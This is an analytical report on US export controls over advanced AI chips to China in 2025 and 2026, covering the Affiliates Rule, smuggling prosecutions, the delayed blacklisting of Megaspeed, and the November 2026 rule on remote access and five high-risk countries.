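BIS closed this gap on September 30, 2025, with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed parties. BIS counted the owners' shares together, so the rule covered a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another. This moved much of the work from BIS to exporters, who now had to find out who owned their customers instead of checking a name against a list.

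The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of the Busan truce. Shortly before the year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. On November 9, China's commerce ministry announced that it would suspend its export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, citing the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching dates make an exchange likely, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treats the American extension as part of the truce.

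Suspending the Affiliates Rule mattered less for the most powerful AI chips, because under the headquarters test they already need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, regardless of who is on the Entity List. The rule would have mattered more for goods that don't otherwise need a license, such as weaker processors and many parts of chipmaking machines, and for joint ventures that several listed companies own together.

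The AI Action Plan didn't recommend an ownership rule, so suspending the rule didn't go against the plan's recommendations. But BIS had issued it two months after the plan to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, and the administration suspended it six weeks later for trade reasons, although those companies hadn't changed how they buy.

### Operation Gatekeeper

On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, federal prosecutors in Houston unsealed a case about smuggled H100 and H200 chips. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the investigation, which officials called Operation Gatekeeper.

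Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of the chips using false shipping papers. More than $50 million in payment for the chips came by wire transfer from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court scheduled sentencing for February 2026.

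Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, alleging that buyers told American suppliers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where no export license was needed. Workers at US warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, allegedly recruited people to inspect the chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

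The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, which together come to less than a third of the value of what Hsu admitted to exporting or trying to export.

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that BIS investigators' affidavits in the case called these chips some of the most sensitive technology under US export law, even as the president was preparing to let Nvidia sell one of them to China. Hsu's exports were still illegal without a license, but the January rule makes it harder to argue that the chips did harm simply by reaching China. Prosecutors can still argue that smuggling keeps the government from knowing who gets the chips.

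### The $2.5 billion server case

The largest case became public on March 19, 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* accuses Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun of conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Liaw co-founded the American server maker Super Micro and sat on its board, Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro.

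According to the indictment, the route had four stages:

1. The Southeast Asian company ordered the servers and claimed to be their final user.
2. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan.
3. From Taiwan they went to the company in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. The most specific allegation is that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though people often describe the full $2.5 billion as smuggled.

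The case matters for the plan's monitoring recommendation because the defendants allegedly prepared for inspections. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers when it audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real servers had already gone to China. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a security camera filmed Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

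An officer who compares serial numbers in a warehouse with a list could therefore approve a room full of empty metal cases. To catch this, officers would need to switch on at least a sample of the servers, which takes more time and technical skill. Doubling the number of visits without changing the checks would probably do little against smugglers this well prepared. Even a perfect inspection in December would have come seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had left.

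Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large.

*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, cites the case as evidence that the government can't rely on companies to police their own sales. If the allegations are true, a board member helped deceive his own company's auditors, which makes that conclusion hard to dispute.

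### Other cases and routes

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) says he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million of servers to China. In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that the supposed buyer of chips was a real-estate firm that had never completed a property deal. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. They say 74 of the servers entered China.

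A Chinese-owned company can buy advanced chips for an American data center without a license, because a sale inside the United States isn't an export. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some such companies had later leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Whether that breaks the rules depends on where the chips go and who receives them.

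### Fines on companies

BIS reports that penalties from its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The total combines two kinds of payment.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties, which BIS imposes itself | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

One settlement accounts for most of the rise in administrative penalties. On July 28, 2025, five days after the plan came out, BIS fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for supplying chip design software and hardware to blacklisted parties in China. Without that fine, the 2025 total would have been about $13 million. Kessler said in July 2026 that administrative penalties had already doubled again that year. A $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment for a blacklisted company,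 accounts for more than the whole increase. The other large settlement he cited was with Bosch, for $36 million.

These are serious penalties, and the one against Applied Materials was the legal maximum. But none of the three companies was penalized for diverting AI chips, the subject of the plan's enforcement passage. The Cadence investigation was also nearly over when the White House published the plan, so the plan can't have prompted it. The Cadence settlement may still make chip sellers more careful. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* (2025), the trade lawyer Michael Huneke calls it the first major corporate case based on "an awareness of a high probability" that goods were going to a prohibited buyer, rather than on certain knowledge. A server maker that ignores obvious signs that a customer is a front company could be liable on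 the same basis.

BIS's head of enforcement thinks that the maximum fine is too low. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that the limit is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Suppose a company makes illegal sales worth $V$ at a profit margin of $m$, and has a probability $p$ of receiving the maximum fine. On average it gains

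$$mV - 2pV,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is less than $m/2$. With a margin of 20 percent, illegal sales would pay as long as the chance of the fine was below 10 percent. This leaves out prison, legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, all of which deter large public companies more than they deter a shell company with one employee.

### Estimates of how many chips smugglers move

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate, which CNAS published in 2025, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. The range is wide because CNAS had to infer the total from incomplete evidence, including press reports of particular deals. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips entered China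 in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025.

The criminal cases provide a rough check. The table converts dollar values to chips by assuming $40,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server's cost.

| What the figure covers | Value | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exports and attempted exports that Hsu admitted, October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million | 4,000 |
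| Alleged Super Micro diversion, late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million | 13,000 |
| Alleged exports by Lui | More than $300 million | 7,500 |
| All servers bought by the Southeast Asian company, 2024 and 2025 | About $2.5 billion | 63,000 |
| Financial Times estimate for three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | 25,000 |
| CNAS estimate for 2024 | Not given in dollars | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |

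The first three rows add up to almost $1 billion, or about 24,000 chips. If nearly all of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China, the cases would cover more than 70,000 chips. The lower end of CNAS's range therefore looks too low for a typical recent year. The cases aren't enough to judge how accurate the upper end is, because they include only smugglers whom the authorities found.

### Do the prosecutions show that enforcement works?

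On an optimistic reading, the government is catching people it used to miss. Indictments rose by 45 percent in 2025, two of the main defendants have pleaded guilty, and investigators traced a scheme that reached the board of a major American company. Inventing brands, renting warehouses and building replica servers also costs smugglers money, which raises the price their customers pay for each chip. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports a larger BIS budget, argues that the controls have already hampered China's access to advanced AI hardware, even though smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of chips.

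On the pessimistic reading, the authorities acted late. If the indictment is right, $510 million of servers left in about three weeks, and the arrests came ten months later. A conviction wouldn't recover the chips, which can be used to train models for years while the case goes through the courts. Liaw's next court date is about two years after those shipments.

Choosing between these readings requires knowing what share of smuggled chips investigators find, but nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips a year, CNAS's middle estimate, the 24,000 chips in the cases would be about 17 percent of one year's trade and a smaller share of the roughly two years the cases span. Most smuggling would then have gone undetected. If smugglers moved 30,000 a year, investigators would have found a large part of the total.

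The dates also limit what these cases can show about the plan. Hsu's exports ended in May 2025, and the $510 million of servers had left by the middle of that month, before the White House published the plan. The arrests came afterwards, but they were for crimes committed when BIS had less money and fewer staff. Diversion that began after July 2025 may not reach court until 2027 or later.

Prices in China could be an earlier signal, because smuggled chips should cost more when smuggling gets harder. H200 server prices there tripled in the year to October 2026. Stronger enforcement may have contributed, but so may growing demand and Beijing's import limits.

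## Megaspeed: how one suspected diversion case was handled

BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, in 2024 and added it to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. The treasury secretary has publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. Former Commerce officials allege that their superiors obstructed chip-smuggling cases, which Commerce denies. Because so many officials have talked, outsiders can follow this case from first suspicion to sanction in more detail than most.

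### The suspicions about Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out the computing power of Nvidia chips. In October 2025 Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate the company. In an announcement carried by SWARK Today, *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025), Cotton's office called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Cotton wanted Commerce to examine Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership, affiliations, or ties to U.S chip companies".

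Ownership matters because, under the headquarters test, a secretly Chinese-controlled Megaspeed would have needed licenses even for chips that never left Southeast Asia. At the time, an independent Megaspeed could buy the chips without a license but couldn't send them on to China. It could generally rent them to Chinese customers over the internet, which BIS didn't broadly restrict until November 2026, so finding Chinese users on Megaspeed's machines would not have proved a violation. Investigators had to establish who controlled the company or where the machines were.

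Reports differ on how much hardware is involved. Cotton's office wrote of "billions of dollars" of chips. The New York Times put Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion in October 2025. The Information later reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years, according to *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026). The last two figures are not directly comparable because the Times counted purchases and The Information alleged shipments to China.

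No US agency has publicly confirmed the $7.5 billion figure. If it is right, this is the largest known diversion case, three times the size of the Super Micro server case. At $40,000 per chip, it would be almost 190,000 chips, or about 94,000 a year, which is two-thirds of CNAS's middle estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China in 2024.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit exports, and in November 2026 that it took its obligations under American export law "extremely seriously", according to the Associated Press's *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). It has since hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

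Nvidia maintains that it complied with the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, quote him as saying it was "my belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. The Cadence settlement showed that a seller's lack of certainty is not a complete defense. But a Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of his testimony that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

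### The inquiry and the Singapore inspection

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales were important because many Nvidia chips reach their users inside servers that other companies build and sell.

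In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. She left Megaspeed that August, according to the company.

Neither department has said what the agents found. A visit in Singapore could not have shown what was in a subsidiary's data center in Malaysia. Counting machines also doesn't prove much, because some could be replicas, as alleged in the Super Micro case. The interview may have been more useful than the inspection, since a false statement to BIS is itself a violation.

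Nvidia's decision to stop selling was probably the most effective step anyone took that year, but it had limits. A company's internal list doesn't bind server makers or resellers that already have the chips, as an Entity List entry would have. Its effectiveness also depends on how well the company knows its customers. Huang testified in December 2026 that Nvidia was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, including some affiliates it had learned about from recent news reports.

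### The transfer to the Justice Department

The two departments say that Justice "took the lead role in the criminal investigation" after the June inspection, but do not say when. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Justice had asked Commerce for the case. Commerce then paused its own inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

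That sequence is normal. Prosecutors often ask a regulator to hold off, because two sets of agents interviewing the same witnesses can produce conflicting statements that a defense lawyer will use. A criminal case can also lead to prison sentences, which BIS can't impose.

Wu (2026), writing for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, summarizes reports in the Times and Bloomberg that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. A company that has received a request for records is entitled to have its lawyer call the investigators. The mention of Kessler could have been incidental or a form of pressure, and nobody has published what Teter said.

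The departments wrote that they wanted to "address inaccurate information", but they did not mention Teter or say whether Commerce had paused its work. They gave no dates between June 2025 and November 2026. They also did not explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, which was the main complaint against Commerce that week.

### How the listing committee works

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. To list a company, the committee needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them.

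Under the EAR, any member agency can propose adding a company. The committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait. Adding a company takes a simple majority, while removing one takes a unanimous vote. An agency that loses a vote can appeal to two higher committees, the second at cabinet level, and finally to the president.

On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had favored listing Megaspeed "for months", Rogelberg reports. "But Commerce has the pen," Bessent added. (War is the administration's name for the Defense Department, and USTR is the US Trade Representative.)

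In theory, those departments should have had enough votes to win. The trade representative has no seat, but State, Defense and Treasury would be three votes out of five. If Treasury wasn't taking part, State and Defense would have had two votes out of four and needed Energy, whose position nobody has reported. So either Treasury had no vote on this case, the matter never reached a formal vote, or a majority supported the listing and it still didn't happen. There is no public record of a vote before November.

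In Washington, "the pen" means control of the draft, and here the term is almost literal. A committee decision does not affect exporters until BIS writes it up as an amendment to the EAR and sends it to the Federal Register. The chair also circulates the proposals. An agency in that position can delay a great deal without voting no, especially if the other agencies do not want to force a vote they would have to defend before the president.

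BIS could also have written to individual sellers, without going through the committee, to tell them that they needed a license to supply Megaspeed, much as it had told Nvidia about the H20. Such letters are usually private, so BIS may have sent one about Megaspeed to a server maker without the public knowing. The missing listing therefore doesn't prove that Commerce did nothing to restrict sales to Megaspeed.

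### The competing explanations for the delay

Bessent attributed the delay to Commerce. Axios reported that Lutnick had spent months "undoing" efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable, and that Bessent had confronted him about it in the White House Situation Room after the midterm elections. Bessent declined to discuss the meeting.

His account has weaknesses. Bessent had led the trade talks that produced the October 2025 truce with China, so if the truce delayed new listings, he shares some of the responsibility. He also told CNBC that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not get "any Nvidia chips above H100s", but Trump had approved the H200, which is above the H100 in Nvidia's range. Either Bessent misspoke or senior officials had different ideas about which chips BIS was supposed to keep from China.

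The former Commerce officials who spoke to CBS News described a broader problem. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the CBS report that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Investigators became so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking their cases to the FBI. If Megaspeed was one of those cases, this account is consistent with the official one, because investigators could have quietly invited the Justice Department to ask for the file.

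CBS News' earlier report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, quotes former officials complaining of "chaos" and "micromanaging". Tom's Hardware relays similar findings from Bloomberg, whose sources said Kessler insisted on personally examining nearly every license application. BIS had also lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff. This evidence concerns licensing, but it suggests a more mundane explanation for delay, that too few people had too many decisions to make.

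Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has blamed Kessler. That fits the way the interagency committee works, since Kessler's bureau runs it. But Kessler reports to Lutnick, and in at least one other dispute he seems to have been passing on Lutnick's views. The New York Times reported that when officials wanted Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent, Kessler told them Lutnick was concerned that canceling would stop the shipment of 100,000 advanced chips.

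Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations in the CBS report "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). In their joint statement, Commerce and Justice credited the Megaspeed investigation to "excellent work" under Lutnick and pointed out that prosecutors under Trump had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations. The charges are good evidence that the government as a whole was pursuing smugglers, but weaker evidence about Commerce, because prosecutions would have continued even if its investigators had been forced to take their cases elsewhere.

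From November 2025, a general reluctance to upset the truce is enough to explain why BIS didn't list Megaspeed, without any special favor to Nvidia. Reuters reported in June 2026 that BIS was also holding back on listing more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek. But the truce can't explain why BIS didn't list Megaspeed from June to October 2025, when BIS was adding other companies to the list and had already inspected Megaspeed.

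Justice's request for the case might explain those earlier months if prosecutors also asked Commerce not to list the company, since a listing can warn suspects that they are under investigation. But agents had already entered Megaspeed's premises and questioned its chief executive, so little secrecy was left to protect. BIS eventually listed the company while the criminal investigation was still open, which suggests that the listing did not have to wait for the investigation to end. Justice may have dropped an objection by then, but neither department has said that Justice had one.

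The claim that Lutnick or Kessler deliberately protected Nvidia rests mostly on unnamed officials and on inference from the delay. Lutnick's reported fear of a trade war would have been reason enough to resist the listing, whatever he thought of Nvidia.

### Huang's resignation and the November listing

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had looked into Megaspeed and found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

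Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated its CEO on November 23, 11 days after he resigned, and Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed hours later, as described in Inquisitr's *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO* (2026). BIS applied the rule that day, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), and scheduled it for the Federal Register of November 25. The blacklisting came some 17 months after the inspection in Singapore but only ten days after Bessent's interview.

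Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, three of which have Megaspeed in their names. BIS based the listings on the risk of diversion. It did not say in the rule that any diversion had occurred, or identify the chips or recipients that might have been involved. Exporters now need a license to send any of the seven companies items subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial.

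BIS probably had to name the affiliates separately because it had kept the Affiliates Rule suspended. For now, the listing doesn't cover any subsidiary that BIS doesn't know about.

The listing matters less for the most advanced chips than for weaker processors, networking equipment and other goods that Megaspeed could otherwise still have bought. Four days before the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had begun requiring licenses to send the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and two other countries, so Megaspeed would have needed a license for them anyway. The listing means that BIS will almost certainly refuse it.

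One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, belongs to the Chinese internet company Alibaba, according to Reuters. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights. BIS had earlier approved 75,000 advanced chips for Alibaba itself. The two decisions are legally consistent, since the government reviewed the approved sales and the Apex decision concerns the risk of unreviewed transfers, but they are harder to reconcile as a judgment about whether Alibaba should have such chips.

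### Information, authority and the will to act

By June 2025 the government knew enough to demand Nvidia's records, inspect Megaspeed with another country's police and interview its chief executive. Officials very likely had "specific and articulable facts" about a significant risk by then. They may have found much stronger evidence over the next 17 months, and if Justice brings charges, the court papers could show when. But BIS cited only a risk in November 2026, and several departments had thought the case for listing was strong enough months earlier.

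The US government also had the authority to act, but it was awkwardly divided among departments. Commerce controlled the drafting, Justice had the criminal case, and the departments most eager for a listing could have forced a decision but apparently didn't. Singapore cooperated with the inspection. After the listing, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he didn't want companies to use his country as "a conduit" around American controls.

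Unwillingness to act was therefore the most likely obstacle, at least from November 2025 onward. BIS ended its year-long pause within two weeks of Huang's resignation, although none of the published reasons for the listing depended on it. Officials seem to have acted once the scandal made waiting a bigger problem than offending Beijing.

The Megaspeed case points to a weakness in the AI Action Plan, whose enforcement passage mostly proposes ways to learn more about diversion. The plan's joint effort with the intelligence agencies could have helped in places, for example by identifying affiliates that Nvidia learned about from the press. But BIS had spotted Megaspeed through its own monitoring in 2024, before the plan existed. The plan recommends no deadline for acting on a suspicion and no way to stop trade negotiations from delaying a listing.

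## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers and high-risk countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's most powerful chips could generally rent them from a data center in another country. BIS closed much of that gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on November 19. It also requires licenses to send advanced chips to five countries where officials see a high risk of diversion. The rule came almost 16 months after the AI Action Plan, whose chip recommendations didn't cover rented computing power.

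### How renting got around the controls

A Chinese developer can train a model remotely on chips it doesn't own in a data center outside China. It uploads its data and programs, runs the training and downloads the finished weights. The chips never enter China, so nobody has exported anything to China that needs a license.

The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014 and left both opinions in place when it imposed the first AI chip controls in 2022. A supplier therefore needed a license to deliver chips to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia, but the company could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without a license.

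Renting out chips leaves the US government with more control than selling them, because the chips stay outside China and the data center's operator can cut off a customer. That control is much more useful for inference, where the customer needs the chips every day, than for training, where the customer keeps the model's weights after losing access.

### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

Some exporters had also come to doubt whether they needed a license to sell chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. On May 31, 2026, BIS said in guidance that they did.

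Whether this was news depends on how one reads BIS's May 2025 announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had incorporated the headquarters test. An exporter could think the announcement suspended the test, or only what the rule had added. BIS took the second view. Morrison Foerster describes "a lack of clarity" about which of the provisions that wrote earlier BIS guidance into the regulations still applied.

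BIS has the better legal argument, since declining to enforce a rule doesn't repeal the older requirements that the rule incorporated. But a company that BIS accused of selling to a subsidiary during that year could cite BIS's announcement, which would make a penalty hard to defend. If Bill Huizenga read the guidance correctly in July, BIS settled the question only for future sales.

By November, the Bureau of Industry and Security was treating the headquarters test as settled law. It called the new control on rented chips "a logical extension of existing controls", reasoning that a company that needs a license to receive the chips shouldn't be able to use large numbers of them remotely without one.

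### When a data center needs a license

The rule requires a license for the chips, not for the rental contract. A company needs a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they are for a data center that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, or whose ultimate parent is. Indirect access also counts, so the requirement still applies if the Chinese customer goes through a reseller.

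The rule can apply to a data center in any foreign country, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead places the affected data centers in countries under US arms embargoes. A data center in Norway needs licensed chips if it serves enough Chinese demand. Chips in a Virginia data center apparently don't need a license because nobody has exported them, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips inside the United States. Some of the bills pending in Congress also deal with remote access.

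Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur, the standard BIS applied to Cadence. A server maker therefore can't avoid the rule by not asking a data center about its customers.

BIS set the threshold for "significant" at more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. For license applications, according to the copy of the EAR on CustomsMobile, exporters calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip. On that method, the limit for the H200 lies between 757 and 758 chips:

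$$757 \times 15{,}832 = 11{,}984{,}824 \qquad 758 \times 15{,}832 = 12{,}000{,}656$$

| Chip | TPP | Most chips allowed without a license | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 71 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so a fifth rack would cross the threshold. H20s don't count toward the threshold because the control covers only chips that meet the EAR's performance thresholds, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below them.

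This limit is low by industry standards. At about 10 kilowatts per server, 95 H200 servers draw less than one megawatt, while large AI data centers use hundreds. But the limit would not have kept the Chinese developer DeepSeek from training its V3 model abroad. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, an Nvidia chip that calculates as fast as the H200. The same run would take about five months on 757 H200s, considerably longer than on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used.

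TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, not its total use over a year. It is also not entirely clear whether the limit applies to each of a data center's Chinese customers separately or to all of them together. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one part of the rule's introduction and for "companies" in another. If the limit applies to each customer, a data center could rent 700 H200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license. If it applies to all of them together, which seems closer to BIS's purpose, a second customer renting that many would put the data center over the limit.

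An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's chips over several buildings, because the threshold covers "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That would be sensible compliance, but separation could also be used to evade the limit. A Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of ten operators with unconnected networks. It couldn't easily combine them for one large training run, but it could use them for inference or for many smaller experiments.

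### Existing chips, exemptions and the 90-day deadline

The rule covers later changes of use as well as new shipments, because data centers could otherwise have stocked up on chips before taking on Chinese customers. Under the EAR, a "transfer" within a country includes a change in what an item is used for, even if the item never moves. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and then starts providing Chinese customers with more than the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license, whether or not it took part in the original export.

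The control also applies to other products that contain the chip. Foreign-made goods with only a small share of American parts normally fall outside the EAR under a de minimis allowance. According to Morrison Foerster, companies can't use that allowance here if they know of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer. It reasoned that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on recommendations. It will be hard to police, because the chips that run a recommender can train a language model just as well. A data center's operator usually knows who is renting its chips and how heavily the chips are being used, but not necessarily what the customer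 is computing.

Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is surprisingly mild, since BIS can normally fine anyone who breaks a license requirement. It may be mild because BIS had said for years that such services were outside its rules. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", and the 2009 and 2014 opinions would help any data center contesting them.

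BIS will review these applications case by case, which makes the rule less strict than many headlines suggested. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data center in Malaysia, but the review is more lenient if the company rents them from someone else. BIS could also license Chinese companies to rent Blackwell chips abroad, although it won't license the sale of those chips to China. The rule's effect will depend largely on how BIS uses its discretion, and BIS had not published any decisions by December 6.

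The rule is hard to reconcile with the January policy on sales. A foreign data center now needs a license to rent 758 H200s to Tencent, but BIS had already approved the export of 150,000 chips to Tencent and its subsidiaries, almost 200 times as many. The two policies are legally consistent, since rentals and exports both require a license. But if officials believe 758 chips are enough to threaten national security, they need a good reason for approving 150,000.

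### Licenses for five countries

The rule's other main part addresses smuggling more directly. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, unless the customer is an American company. BIS says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

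Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries. All seven companies that BIS added to the Entity List four days later, including Megaspeed, are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. There is much less public evidence about Indonesia and Brazil. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish, or it may have wanted to block the places where smugglers would go next.

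A license requirement lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave, which it could not do in the $2.5 billion server case. If a similar company in one of these countries ordered thousands of servers today, the seller would have to name it in an application and state the total TPP. BIS could ask why a little-known firm needed so much computing power, visit the firm, or deny the license. Smugglers can still lie in an application or set up the next front company in a country that isn't on the list.

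Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a license. The exporter must report the shipments, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS has some reason to trust these companies more, since American courts have jurisdiction over them and their managers. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over foreign rivals, which have to wait for a license to build in Malaysia. That fits the AI Action Plan's goal of exporting American technology, though BIS presented the exemption as part of a security rule.

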